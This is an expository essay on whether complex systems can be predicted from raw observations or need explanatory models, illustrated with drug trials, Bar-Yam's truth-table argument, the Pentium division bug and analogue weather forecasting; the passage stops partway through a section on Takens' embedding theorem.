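# Explanatory Models and Raw Observations in Predicting Complex Systems Under Unobserved Conditions

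## The question and its terms

A complex system, such as a human body, an ecosystem, an economy or a large computer program, is one whose behaviour depends on many things at once. Nobody can observe such a system in all the circumstances it may meet, so predicting what it will do in new circumstances means reasoning from recorded cases to an unrecorded one. Some people hold that a large enough record is sufficient for this, while others hold that past cases have no bearing on a new one without a model of the system.

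### A drug trial and a patient outside it

Suppose a company tests a new tablet for high blood pressure on 2,000 adults aged 40 to 65 who take no other medicine. It randomly assigns them to 20 mg a day, 40 mg a day or a placebo. After twelve weeks, blood pressure has fallen 8 points more on 20 mg than on the placebo, and 12 points more on 40 mg. A doctor then prescribes 20 mg to a 78-year-old woman who already takes five medicines, including one for her heart and one for a fungal infection. What can the doctor infer about her from the trial record alone?

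Strictly, the trial does not show what the drug would do for this woman, because nobody like her took part. If chance alone decided who got the drug, the difference between the groups is very probably due to the drug, but that finding is about the people in the trial. A doctor who expects a fall of 8 points in this woman assumes that neither her age nor her five other medicines change the drug's effect. That assumption may well be right, but the trial did not test it.

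Her situation is common, and doctors call it polypharmacy, which means taking many medicines. *Influence of social determinants of health on quality of life*, a study of Spanish patients aged 65 to 74, sets the threshold at five. Trials tend to exclude such patients. *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* cites a review of 305 randomised trials, half of which excluded more than three-quarters of the people who had the illness being studied. In 38 of the trials covered by *Lipid‐Lowering Trials Are Not Representative of Patients Managed in Clinical Practice* (90.5 per cent), the reviewers could not establish whether patients on many medicines had taken part, because the trials reported too little about what else participants were taking.

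People in trials differ from those outside them in ways that could matter. *Correlations between comorbidities in trials and the community* cites an earlier finding that trial participants had, on average, about half as many additional illnesses as people in the community with the same main illness. *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events* cites earlier work on one family of blood-pressure drugs, which found more serious adverse events in routine care than in trials, even after adjusting for age and sex. Sicker people have more such events whatever they take, so this difference does not prove that the drugs do more harm outside trials, but it does make it risky to treat the trials' safety figures as a forecast for everybody.

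### The terms

A *condition* is one complete setting of everything inside or outside the system that can affect its response. For the woman of 78, it includes the dose, her age, the state of her kidneys, her genes and all five medicines. (The word does not mean an illness here.) The *response* is what the system does under a condition, in her case the change in her blood pressure and any side effects.

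A *lookup table* describes a system only by listing observed conditions and the response to each. The trial record is a lookup table if a reader takes from it only what happened to each of the 2,000 participants. Taken literally, that table does not cover even a healthy 50-year-old patient next year, who will differ from every participant in some detail. The useful version has three rows, one for each dose and one for the dummy pill. Whoever made it merged hundreds of different people into each row, assuming that their differences could be averaged away.

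*Interpolation* is prediction for conditions within the ranges and combinations that the data cover, such as a 30 mg dose for a 50-year-old patient on no other medicine. *Extrapolation* is prediction for conditions outside those ranges or combinations, such as an 80 mg dose or a 78-year-old patient. People overlook the combinations. If the trial had included some patients on the heart medicine and others on the antifungal, but nobody on both, a prediction for a patient on both would be an extrapolation, even though each medicine appeared in the data.

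A case is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the data behind the prediction, and *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different one. Another 500 people recruited by the same clinics under the same rules would be in-distribution, while the patients of a geriatric ward would be out-of-distribution. In-distribution cases usually call for interpolation and out-of-distribution cases for extrapolation, but there are exceptions. If the rules admitted people up to 65 but the oldest participant was 64, a new recruit of 65 would be in-distribution and still require a small extrapolation.

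An *explanatory model* is a representation of what produces the responses, from which one can derive responses to unobserved conditions. Baldovin, Cecconi and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction*, ask something similar of models in general: they should allow predictions, and they should help people understand what happens when some component of the system changes. For the drug, a very small model would be

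$$\text{average level in the blood} = \frac{\text{amount absorbed per day}}{\text{clearance}}$$

where clearance is the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug each day. Suppose chemists have found that one liver enzyme does 80 per cent of the clearing, and that the antifungal blocks this enzyme completely. The woman's clearance then drops to a fifth of the usual value and the level in her blood rises fivefold. Her 20 mg would act like 100 mg in a trial participant, a dose that the company never tested. Nobody has observed this. The doctor can derive it anyway, and the derivation can be wrong: the block may be partial, or the kidneys may take over some of the work, or the heart medicine may lower her blood pressure by itself.

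A *learned predictor* is a function fitted to data, such as a neural network, that outputs a response for any input. It may or may not represent what produces the response. An analyst could fit one to the records of a million patients, enter the woman's age, dose and medicines, and get a predicted fall of, say, 7.4 points. That prediction may be excellent if the records include many people on similar mixtures, but the program would give an equally precise-looking number if they included none.

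### Two positions

Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the magazine *Wired*, made the boldest case for data. Anderson (2008), in *The End of Theory*, argued that very large data sets were making the old routine of hypothesis, model and test obsolete. "Correlation is enough," he wrote. He took most of his examples from Google. It ranked web pages by statistics on incoming links, with no theory of why one page is better than another, and translated between languages without "knowing" them. His example from science was the biologist Craig Venter, who discovered thousands of species of bacteria and other life forms by sequencing DNA from seawater and air, but could say almost nothing else about them.

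These are real successes, but they rely on more theory than Anderson acknowledged. A stretch of DNA that matches nothing in the database is a sign of a new species only to someone who already believes that species differ in their DNA. It is also unclear whether anybody holds the view in this form. Anderson quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that one can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig replied that he had never said this and disagreed with it, and that Anderson later told him, "I was going for a reaction." Norvig had actually proposed having a computer learn a model quickly from data instead of having a person derive one laboriously by thought.

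The statistician Leo Breiman had already made a more careful argument of that kind in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He described nature as a black box that turns input variables into responses. Most statisticians, he wrote, assume that a simple equation with random noise fills the box, then draw conclusions about nature from the numbers they have fitted. He objected that many equations fit about equally well. With 30 input variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear equation. Generally, many of the resulting equations have errors within one per cent of the best, but each gives a different picture of which variables matter. He preferred to treat the inside of the box as unknown, fit whatever algorithm predicts best, and judge it by a *held-out test*, which uses data that the analyst kept out of the fitting.

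His results supported his argument. On a data set of letters of the alphabet, a single decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) misclassified 12.4 per cent of the test cases. A "forest" of many such trees, each built with some randomness and voting on the class, misclassified 3.4 per cent.

Breiman was criticising ready-made statistical equations, which are not explanatory models in the sense above, so most of his criticism does not apply to an account of liver enzymes. He also stated the one assumption behind the theory of his methods, that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Under that assumption, a good score on a held-out test is evidence about further cases from the same source. The woman of 78 comes from a different source, so Breiman's argument does not cover her. In practice, he also used more subject knowledge than his picture of the black box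 suggests. Before building a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds, he researched the marks that chlorine leaves in the measurements and designed 1,500 yes-or-no questions around them. The tree was 95 per cent accurate.

On the opposite side, Yaneer Bar-Yam, who heads the New England Complex Systems Institute, argues in *The Limits of Phenomenology* (2013) that theory is most necessary in complex biological and social systems, where people think it is least available. Drug trials are one of his main cases. The simplest trial compares treated and untreated patients and records whether they are cured. If severity, sex, age, pregnancy, other diseases and other drugs also matter, each combination needs its own group of patients, large enough to measure the outcomes with the desired precision. He supports this with a theorem on how fast a complete list of responses grows as the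 number of factors increases. He adds that exactly the same condition practically never recurs in real life, so a past observation never directly measures a future one. It can inform a prediction only through some generalisation, which is a model.

The press release for his paper, *The limits of phenomenology* (2013), goes too far in claiming that no number of trials can determine a drug's side effects and harmful interactions. A company can give two specific drugs together to a few hundred volunteers and measure what happens, but it cannot do this for every mixture that patients take. That limit is enough to support the argument.

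Bar-Yam's reply to people who think they are using data alone is that strict empiricism "is not and has never been 'model free.'" An experimenter who ignores a factor has adopted a model in which that factor makes no difference, and one who expects a medium dose to have a medium effect has adopted a model in which responses change smoothly. Bar-Yam also distinguishes models from compression. Compression records existing observations in a shorter form, while a model gives the result of an observation that nobody has made.

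### Hume's problem

The underlying argument goes back to 1748, when David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones. Bread has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them. Yet past experience, Hume wrote in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, gives certain information about "those precise objects only" that it covered. The inference to the next loaf needs a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle in *The Problem of Induction*. Hume saw only two ways to argue for it. Pure reasoning cannot prove it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot prove it either, because every argument from experience already assumes it, which makes the proof circular. Hume did not conclude that people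 should stop predicting, and he thought habit would keep them doing it anyway. Philosophers have since offered many replies, and Henderson notes that a good number of them accept that the problem has no solution. For prediction, this means that data can support a conclusion about a new case only with an added premise that the data did not supply.

### Three questions that people confuse

Much of the disagreement over data and theory comes from treating three questions as one: whether a prediction needs any assumption beyond the data, whether that assumption must be explanatory, and whether a person must understand it.

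Few people dispute that a prediction needs some assumption. Norvig, who is very sympathetic to large data sets, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 513 times in 1,000 flips. Putting the chance of heads on the next flip at 51.3 per cent requires assuming that the future will be like the past and that the price of gold has no effect on the coin. Breiman has to assume that his data are independent draws. The no-free-lunch theorem for learning algorithms is a mathematical version of the same point.

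Hume's argument does not settle whether the assumption has to be explanatory, which is a much harder question. In *Of Probability*, he notes that rhubarb does not purge everyone and opium does not send everyone to sleep. When a medicine fails, he says, philosophers suppose that "secret causes" in the structure of the parts have prevented it from working. The blocked enzyme is such a cause. But a doctor who reasons from the enzyme still assumes that it will work in the next patient as it did in earlier ones. The explanatory model has moved the assumption of uniformity from whole patients to the chemistry inside them. If that chemistry is more constant than the patients are, as there is often good reason to think, the model will apply more widely than a comparison of patients would. Someone still has to check that liver chemistry is in fact more constant.

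Bar-Yam's argument also leaves the question open, because he uses the word "model" very broadly. He counts "this factor makes no difference" as a model, as well as a smooth curve through the data points. By that standard many learned predictors contain models, so his conclusion that prediction needs a model doesn't establish that it needs an *explanatory* one. A practical objection is that good theory is hardest to get for the systems where Bar-Yam most wants it. Baldovin and colleagues, who think that science without models is impossible, point out that biology, medicine and economics have nothing like Newton's laws to build on. Bar-Yam accepts that where no adequate model exists, people will have to decide under uncertainty.

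Whether a person must understand the assumption is also a separate question, and Anderson's essay gets it wrong. A program that predicts well without anyone picturing the system shows only that a good predictor can be opaque. Breiman admitted this about his random forests, giving them an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Anderson, however, describes scientific models as, for the most part, "systems visualized in the minds of scientists", and by that definition any such program appears to show that prediction doesn't need models.

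A model can also be explanatory and still be too big to follow. Baldovin and colleagues mention that when meteorologists turn the equations of fluid motion into a form that a computer can solve, the number of variables easily reaches a billion. The physics is well known, but no forecaster can trace a storm through that many variables by hand. By contrast, a linear equation with five terms is easy to read but, as Breiman's 140,000 candidates suggest, may reveal very little about what produces the response.

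Norvig retells an old story from artificial intelligence in which a student, Sussman, was training a randomly wired neural network to play noughts and crosses. Sussman told his teacher, Minsky, that he had wired it at random so that it would have no preconceptions about the game. Minsky shut his eyes and, when asked why, said he did it so that the room would be empty. In Norvig's reading, the network did have preconceptions, but Sussman did not know what they were because he had wired it at random.

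## How large a description made only of observations must be

Someone with no preconceptions about a system could not infer its response to one condition from its response to another, so to describe the system they would have to record its response to every condition separately. Bar-Yam calculated how long this record would be, and for most systems it is impractically long.

### Deriving the length

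Bar-Yam imagines scientists who study one system and send each other their results in the shortest messages they can. He measures the messages in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. $I$ bits can encode $2^I$ different messages, so identifying one of $N$ possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits. For example, identifying one of eight possibilities takes three bits, because $2^3 = 8$.

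Before they observe anything, the scientists number all the conditions that interest them and all the possible responses, which Bar-Yam calls actions. Specifying one of $N_C$ conditions takes $I_C = \log_2 N_C$ bits, and specifying one of $N_A$ responses takes $I_A = \log_2 N_A$ bits. A message about a single observation has to specify both, so it has $I_C + I_A$ bits.

A complete table can be slightly more economical. If everyone knows the order of the conditions, the scientists can leave out the condition numbers and send only the responses, one after another. That makes $N_C$ entries of $I_A$ bits each. Since $N_C = 2^{I_C}$, the total is

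$$I_S = 2^{I_C} \, I_A$$

No code can shorten this description if any response could go with any condition. There are $N_A$ ways to fill the first row, $N_A$ ways to fill the second, and so on, which makes $N_A^{N_C}$ possible tables. Specifying one takes $\log_2 (N_A^{N_C}) = N_C I_A$ bits, the same total as before.

A table of observations grows exponentially with the number of conditions it covers but only linearly with the number of responses it records. Suppose a drug company wants to account for ten yes-or-no facts about each patient, such as whether they take a certain heart medicine. The table then needs $2^{10}$, or 1,024, rows, one for each kind of patient. To also record whether the drug causes a cough, the company can ask the same patients one more question, which adds one bit to each row. To account for an eleventh fact about the patients, it has to split every row in two and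 recruit 1,024 more kinds of patient. Twenty facts make more than a million kinds, so a trial with 100 patients of each kind would need about 105 million people.

These numbers depend on choices that the scientists make. Recording a dose to the nearest milligram produces a longer list of conditions than recording it as "low" or "high". The scientists also have to guess which factors matter before they have observed anything. Bar-Yam acknowledges this circularity in a technical note and suggests that they start with an arbitrary list and revise it in stages, which seems a fair description of how science works.

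### Dogs, patients and readers

His first example is Ivan Pavlov's experiment, in which dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a bell. Three yes-or-no facts make up the condition: whether the bell has rung at mealtimes in the past, whether it is ringing now, and whether there is food in front of the dog. The table therefore has eight rows, each with one bit recording whether the dog salivates, and an experimenter can easily fill in all of them.

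The table for Bar-Yam's simplest drug trial is even smaller, with two rows (treated and untreated) of one bit each (cured or not). Real trials report the proportion cured, which Bar-Yam allows for by treating a set of probabilities as the response. Recording the proportions for both groups to the nearest per cent takes about 13 bits in total.

Bar-Yam also considers a person reading a sentence. He assumes the sentence has almost 200 letters and that each letter carries about one bit of information, so specifying the sentence takes about 200 bits. English is predictable, so this is well below the almost five bits each letter would carry if all 26 were equally likely at every position. The table then has $2^{200}$ rows, or roughly $10^{60}$, which Bar-Yam compares to the number of atoms in 1,000 suns. It would be too large to write down even if each row recorded only whether the reader nodded.

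The estimate also assumes that the people making the table already know which strings of letters are plausible English, because one bit per letter is right only with that knowledge. Without it, they would have to allow for every string of 200 letters, and there are about $10^{283}$ of those.

### The Pentium division error

Bar-Yam's last example is a computer chip. The input pins carry the condition, the output pins carry the response, and each pin is either on or off. He argues that nobody can adequately test a chip with more than 200 bits of input by trying inputs and watching outputs. As evidence, he cites errors in Intel's processors in the 1990s and says the Pentium had 273 pins.

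That number is too high for his purpose. Intel's data sheet, *Pentium Processor (510T60, 567T66)* (1994), lists 50 pins for power, 49 for ground, 6 that must stay unconnected and 39 that carry only output. This leaves 27 input pins and 102 that work in both directions, so the chip can take in at most 129 bits at once. The correction makes no practical difference, since a tester who tried a billion inputs a second would still need more than $10^{22}$ years to try all $2^{129}$.

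A processor's response depends on what is in its memory as well as on the input at its pins. The Pentium has two internal memories, called caches, of 8 kilobytes each. Together they hold 131,072 bits, and the number of ways to fill them has more than 39,000 digits. Bar-Yam's definition of a condition includes the system's internal state, but his example counts only the input at the pins, so on this point it understates the number of possible conditions.

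The error came to light when Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. Nicely (2011), in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, recounts that on 4 October 1994 he noticed that a Pentium and an older 486 processor gave different sums. He traced the difference to a single operation, 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. Over the next weeks he ruled out his software and the other hardware in his machine, partly by testing a Pentium on display in an office-supply shop. Intel then told him that it had already noticed the problem in its own testing.

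The engineer Tim Coe later found the worst known case, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The correct answer is 1.33382..., but a flawed Pentium gives 1.33373.... Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could persuade it that they needed the accuracy. In December it gave in and offered to replace them all, at a cost of 475 million dollars.

Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, traces the Pentium's division error to a lookup table. The chip divides much as people do long division, working out one digit of the answer at a time, but in base four. To choose the next digit, it takes the first few bits of the remainder and of the divisor, 11 bits in all, and looks them up in a table that engineers had calculated in advance and built into the chip. The 11 bits give $2^{11}$, or 2,048, entries, and five of them contained 0 where they should have contained 2.

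Intel blamed a script that had failed to copy a few entries onto the chip. Shirriff doubts this. He reconstructed the table by examining the transistors under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, all along one edge. He concludes that the engineers had put that edge in the wrong place because of a mathematical mistake. Pratt (1995) had suspected the same in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*.

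A table of 2,048 entries is small enough to test completely, and Intel built in a circuit to do so. The circuit combined all the entries into a checksum, a number that comes out wrong if any entry differs from the intended one. Shirriff points out that this test could not catch the error, because the entries matched the values Intel intended and those values were wrong. A complete list of responses shows an engineer what a device does, but to judge whether the responses are right she also needs a correct account of what they should be, which Intel did not have.

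In a test of division as a whole, however, each condition is a pair of numbers. Pratt counts about $7 \times 10^{13}$ pairs at single precision (roughly seven significant digits) and $2 \times 10^{31}$ at double precision, leaving out signs and powers of two, which do not affect the error. By his figures, a Pentium does 9 billion divisions in 75 minutes, or 2 million a second. At that speed, one chip would need just over a year for all the single-precision pairs and about $3 \times 10^{17}$ years for the double-precision ones. So Bar-Yam is right that nobody could complete the table for double precision.

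But Intel did not need to check the whole table to find the error before selling the chip. About one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, so a day of random divisions on a working chip would almost certainly have exposed the error, given a reliable way to check the answers. Pratt thinks Intel missed it because of how people choose test cases. Somebody who believes that no division can reach a certain entry will not write a test for it, but random tests are more likely to reach it. The error is better evidence of a wrong belief about the chip than of a table too long to check. Bar-Yam adds that chip makers have since dealt with the problem by dividing chips into modules that they can test separately.

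### Why the responses cannot all be independent

Physics limits how much information a complete description of an object can contain. Bar-Yam puts the limit for a human body at about $10^{31}$ bits. This is the body's *entropy*, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to settle the exact state of every particle in it. In his example of the reader, the table of the person's responses to sentences has about $10^{60}$ entries. Yet these responses come from the body, so a description of the body must already contain whatever determines them. Bar-Yam concludes that the person's responses to different sentences cannot all be independent of each other, which means that nearly all possible tables could not describe any human being.

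The theorem by itself is compatible with a world in which every response is arbitrary. In such a world no model could work, and we could only collect rows of observations. The corollary gives a physical reason to think that people's responses, at least, are not arbitrary.

The corollary doesn't help anyone make a prediction, though, because Bar-Yam claims only that much shorter descriptions exist and doesn't give the length of a useful one. Nobody could measure or store $10^{31}$ bits about a person, and predicting a response from them would require calculating the motion of every particle. A psychologist needs a description still many orders of magnitude shorter, and the corollary doesn't guarantee that she can find one.

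### Compressing data and modelling what is missing

Compression can shrink a table of responses, but only if the table is repetitive. Shirriff found, for example, that the Pentium stores the 2,048 entries of its division table in just 112 rows of circuitry. Neighbouring entries are mostly the same, so one row can cover up to 64 of them.

Intel's engineers could do this because they already had all the entries. Compression does not reduce the number of observations someone must first make, which is why Bar-Yam distinguishes it from modelling. A psychologist who wants to compress the table of responses to sentences must still collect $10^{60}$ responses. If she collects fewer and uses a rule to fill in the rest, Bar-Yam calls that rule a model.

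The same rule can either summarize observations or predict new ones. Pavlov's eight rows fit into one sentence: a dog salivates if there is food, or if the bell is ringing and has rung at mealtimes before. Suppose one experimenter has observed all eight rows and writes this sentence to summarize them, while another has observed only five and writes the same sentence. Both have compressed their data, but the second has also made three predictions, any of which could be wrong. By Bar-Yam's standard, a formula that people fit to past observations and never apply beyond them is not a model. *Fixing science using a new science of science*, the New England Complex Systems Institute's summary of the paper, says scientists should instead look for "what one experiment can tell you about others".

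### How much the theorem proves

Bar-Yam's result is weaker than Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem, to which he compares it. His formula rules out only the method of listing all the cases, whereas no computer program of any kind can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will ever stop. He says the formula is well known in logic as the size of a truth table, which lists a function's output for every combination of inputs.

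Bar-Yam completed the manuscript in August 2013 and published it in 2015 in *Complexity*, a peer-reviewed journal. Referees presumably read it, but there is no public account of their assessment. This matters little for the formula, which anyone can check in a few minutes, though what he infers from it is open to dispute.

One objection is that the formula describes the worst case. It assumes that any pattern of responses is possible, which is true of very few real systems. If each of twenty yes-or-no factors changes a patient's blood pressure by a fixed amount, whatever the others are, then a starting level and one effect per factor describe the whole system. That is 21 numbers, whereas the table has 1,048,576 rows. Bar-Yam would not dispute this, since his own corollary implies that real systems have structure. He answers that anyone who uses the 21 numbers has assumed that the factors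 do not interact. Observations may well show that assumption to be false, but without the full table they cannot show that it is true of every combination. The formula gives the size of a description that assumes nothing, and he thinks nobody actually uses such a description.

A complete description is also often unnecessary. A person who read one sentence every second for 80 years would read about 2.5 billion, so nearly all of the $10^{60}$ rows describe sentences that this person would never see. A tester who only wants to know how often a system fails can use a sample. If 30 billion random divisions produce no error, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one random division in 10 billion goes wrong. The number of possible divisions does not affect that calculation. This seriously limits Bar-Yam's argument, because an average failure rate is enough for many purposes.

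An error rate measured on a sample holds only for cases that come up in the same way as the sample. The Pentium's error rate, for example, depended heavily on which numbers it was dividing. Pratt simulated a long calculation that started from 1 and added, subtracted, multiplied and divided at random. In 50 million divisions he found 12 errors, or about one in 4 million, some two thousand times the rate for random numbers. He then took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided them by one another. About one division in 400 was off by at least one part in a million.

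Intel and IBM disagreed about how often the Pentium would make errors because they made different assumptions about the numbers people would use. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, argued that customers might meet one every few days, because the numbers in ordinary spreadsheets are far from random. Thomas Nicely mostly sided with Intel, noting that about a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without anyone noticing the problem. He was probably right about typical users, but his own calculation was not typical, and he could not have used tests on random numbers to predict how it would turn out. Predicting what will happen to a particular user from a sample requires some view of which conditions that user will meet.

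The formula doesn't determine what kind of assumption has to fill the gap. Suppose we assume that a reader's response depends only on the first word of the sentence. With 10,000 possible first words, this cuts the table from $10^{60}$ rows to 10,000, which a determined psychologist could fill in. The rule is silly, but the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer a good theory of how people understand language, since both make the table short enough to use.

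Bar-Yam prefers explicit theories because he thinks strict empiricism relies on weaker, hidden assumptions, such as that conditions recur and that results carry over to new ones. He considers these assumptions weaker mainly because people adopt them without testing them. That is a good criticism of untested assumptions, but a causal theory can be untested too. The criticism also does not apply to someone who fits a neural network to data and then checks it under many kinds of new conditions, even if nobody can say what the network represents.

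## Forecasting by finding a similar past

A forecaster with old weather maps but no theory of the atmosphere can still make a forecast. She finds the past day whose map looks most like today's and predicts that tomorrow will look like the day that followed it. Meteorologists call this the method of analogues, where an analogue is a past state that closely resembles the present one. Today's state is the condition, what comes next is the response, and the old maps are the lookup table. The method describes a changing system using only the record of its past.

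Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012) write in *The prediction of future from the past* that weather forecasters worked roughly this way until the First World War, drawing on their memory of past patterns. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had already argued that knowing the same causes have the same effects is not much use in a world where "the same antecedents never again concur". The forecaster has to assume that similar causes have similar effects, and also has to find a similar case. In most complex systems, the lack of a similar state in the record is a bigger problem than the butterfly effect, the tendency of similar states to diverge.

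### How long the record must be

Physicists picture the state of a system as a point in a *state space*, which has one dimension for each number needed to describe the system. A pendulum's state consists of its position and velocity, so its state space is a plane. As the system changes, the point moves. An analogue is an earlier position of the point close to its current one.

The point rarely moves through the whole space. In a system that loses energy to friction, the point settles onto a smaller set of states, called the *attractor*. A pendulum clock, whose falling weight makes up for the friction, settles into one repeating swing, which traces a closed loop in the plane. The loop is one-dimensional because one number, the stage of the swing, locates the clock on it. The *effective dimension* $D$ of a system is the dimension of its attractor, or roughly how many independent numbers are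 needed to locate the system there. $D$ need not be a whole number and can be much smaller than the number of variables.

Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a system confined to a bounded region will, with negligible exceptions, eventually come back close to where it started. So analogues exist, but the theorem gives no waiting time. Mark Kac supplied one in 1947. His lemma covers systems that, in the long run, visit every part of their attractor in fixed proportions. For such a system, the mean time between visits to a region $A$ is

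$$\langle \tau_A \rangle = \frac{1}{P(A)}$$

where $P(A)$ is the fraction of time the system spends in $A$, and the unit of time is the interval between observations. This is easy to see by counting. If a system spends 1 per cent of its time in some region, then 10,000 observations will include about 100 from that region, and these will be 100 observations apart on average.

Now let the region be all the states close enough to today's to count as analogues. Suppose that each of the $D$ numbers has to match today's to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its range. A randomly chosen past state matches on one number with a probability of about $\varepsilon$, and on all of them with a probability of about $\varepsilon^D$. By Kac's lemma, the forecaster therefore needs a record of about

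$$M \sim \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D}$$

observations. At 5 per cent precision, $1/\varepsilon$ is 20. A system with three effective dimensions then needs $20^3$, or 8,000, observations, which is 22 years of daily records. With seven dimensions it needs $20^7$, or 1.28 billion, which is 3.5 million years. These are average waits, and a forecaster who wants to be fairly sure of success needs longer. By a formula that Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, take from earlier work by the meteorologist Huug van den Dool, a 95 per cent chance of finding an analogue requires about three times as many observations.

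This is the same exponential growth that Bar-Yam found, with 20 distinguishable values for each factor instead of two. But the exponent here is the effective dimension, not the number of variables, so a system with many variables may still have a table of manageable size.

Cecconi and colleagues tested the formula on a simplified model of the atmosphere that Edward Lorenz devised in 1996, a ring of variables that each represent the weather at one point on a circle of latitude. The effective dimension was about 3.1 with 21 variables and about 6.6 with 20. It usually rises with the number of variables, and the researchers chose these settings to show that it need not. They then picked 1,000 states and searched simulated records for the best match to each. About 100 recorded states were enough for a match within 1 per cent of the attractor's size in the 21-variable system, but 10 million were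 not enough in the 20-variable system. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, estimated that the 20-variable system would need a billion or more, apparently by extending the fitted curve, since the simulated records stopped at 10 million.

Both numbers are far below the simple formula's estimates of 1.6 million for the first system and 16 trillion for the second. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the shape of the attractor and how distance is measured. It is better for estimating how fast the number of observations needed grows as the match gets closer. Finding a match twice as close takes about 8 times as many observations in three dimensions and 128 times as many in seven.

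### Searching the weather records

Lorenz had tried the method on the real atmosphere in 1969. He wanted to know how fast small errors in a forecast grow, not to make forecasts, which he thought should come from the equations of physics. Two nearly identical days would have shown him this, because one is in effect the other plus a small error. He used twice-daily heights of three pressure surfaces from 1963 to 1967, at about 1,000 points across the Northern Hemisphere. According to *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, he compared more than 400,000 pairs of states from the same time of year in different years. Lorenz reported "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", and even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as an average pair.

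Van den Dool later calculated, in *Searching for analogs, how long must we wait?* (1994), that meteorologists would need about $10^{30}$ years of records to find two flow patterns that match across the hemisphere to within measurement error. The universe is only about $10^{10}$ years old. In *Prediction and Inference*, Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024) guess that the atmosphere has between 1,000 and 10,000 effective dimensions, which would require even longer records. At 5 per cent precision, van den Dool's figure would correspond to only about 25 dimensions, probably because it describes large patterns of flow rather than the atmosphere in all its detail. Either estimate rules out searching past weather for a match across the whole hemisphere.

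The forecaster must also decide what counts as similar. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an explainer on a US government climate site, discusses forecasts of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. Six past cases that forecasters picked as analogues later developed in widely different ways. One reason, according to the explainer, is that the selection criteria always leave out something relevant. Hosni and Vulpiani quote an old question from statistical physics: "how do you know you have taken enough variables"? If supposedly similar states soon diverge, a forecaster may suspect that a variable is missing but still has to guess which one.

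### Dimension and chaos

The shortage of analogues comes from the number of dimensions, not from chaos. Cecconi and colleagues make this point with a chain of regular oscillators. The same is true of seven one-handed clocks running at unrelated speeds, which are not chaotic. A forecaster who knows the seven speeds can predict all the hands for as long as the clocks keep running, but one who has only the record of past positions must wait until all seven hands are back near their present positions. If each hand must fall within the same twentieth of its dial, the average wait is 1.28 billion observations.

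Chaos sets a separate limit. In a chaotic system, a small difference $\delta_0$ between two states grows exponentially, so that after a time $t$ it is about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. The rate $\lambda$ is the system's Lyapunov exponent. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of $\Delta$, her forecast remains useful for a time of about

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

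$\delta_0$ is the distance from the present state for an analogue, and the error in measuring the present state for a model. That error is never zero, so even a forecaster with perfect equations faces this limit. In the 1960s, meteorologists used models of the real atmosphere to estimate that small errors double in about five days.

Extending an analogue forecast is much harder than extending a model's forecast. If errors double every five days, measuring the present state ten times more accurately adds about 17 days to a model's forecast, as long as the errors stay small. An analogue ten times closer would add the same amount, but in a system with seven dimensions, finding one would require a record 10 million times as long. As Baldovin and colleagues point out, a forecaster who has the equations gains little from knowing past states and should concentrate on measuring the present one. Chaos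 still limits physics-based weather models and the learned models that now compete with them, but neither kind needs the weather to repeat itself.

### Why tides were easier

Tides are the standard example of successful prediction from past records. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the governing equations, but applying them to a particular harbour requires details of the coast and sea floor that are only partly known. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead treated the water level as a sum of 10 or 20 regular waves and used the harbour's own record to work out the size and timing of each. Kelvin built a machine of gears and pulleys to add up the waves, and harbours relied on such machines until digital computers replaced them.

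Water in a harbour also swirls and ripples in many small ways, so its full effective dimension must be very large. But a ship's captain only needs to know the water level, and later analyses of tide records found only three or four effective dimensions at that scale. Cecconi and colleagues reproduced the effect with another of Lorenz's toy atmospheres, in which five large, slow variables each drive ten small, fast ones. The whole system had about ten effective dimensions. When they accepted matches so rough that the fast variables hardly counted, the system behaved as if it had about three. Mediocre analogues were therefore good enough to predict the slow variables, and errors in the slow variables also grew more slowly.

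Hosni and Vulpiani overstate the role of past records when they count tides among the few successes of the method of analogues. Kelvin's method assumes that the tide is a sum of waves and takes their frequencies from astronomy, since the Moon and the Sun drive the tides. It does not look for a similar day in the past. The record supplies only the local numbers, such as the sizes of the waves, and only for the harbour as it was. If engineers dredge the harbour, the frequencies will stay the same, but the sizes of the waves may change by an amount that the old record cannot show.

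### Recovering variables nobody measured

So far the forecaster has known every variable that matters, but usually she can measure only one or two. The mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 that the recent history of one variable can take the place of the others. For example, a thermometer reading of 15 degrees does not show whether the air is warming or cooling, but comparing it with two earlier readings probably does.

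More exactly, if a deterministic system has effective dimension $D$, then a list of $m$ readings of one variable, taken at regular intervals, generally identifies the system's state when

$$m \geq 2[D] + 1$$

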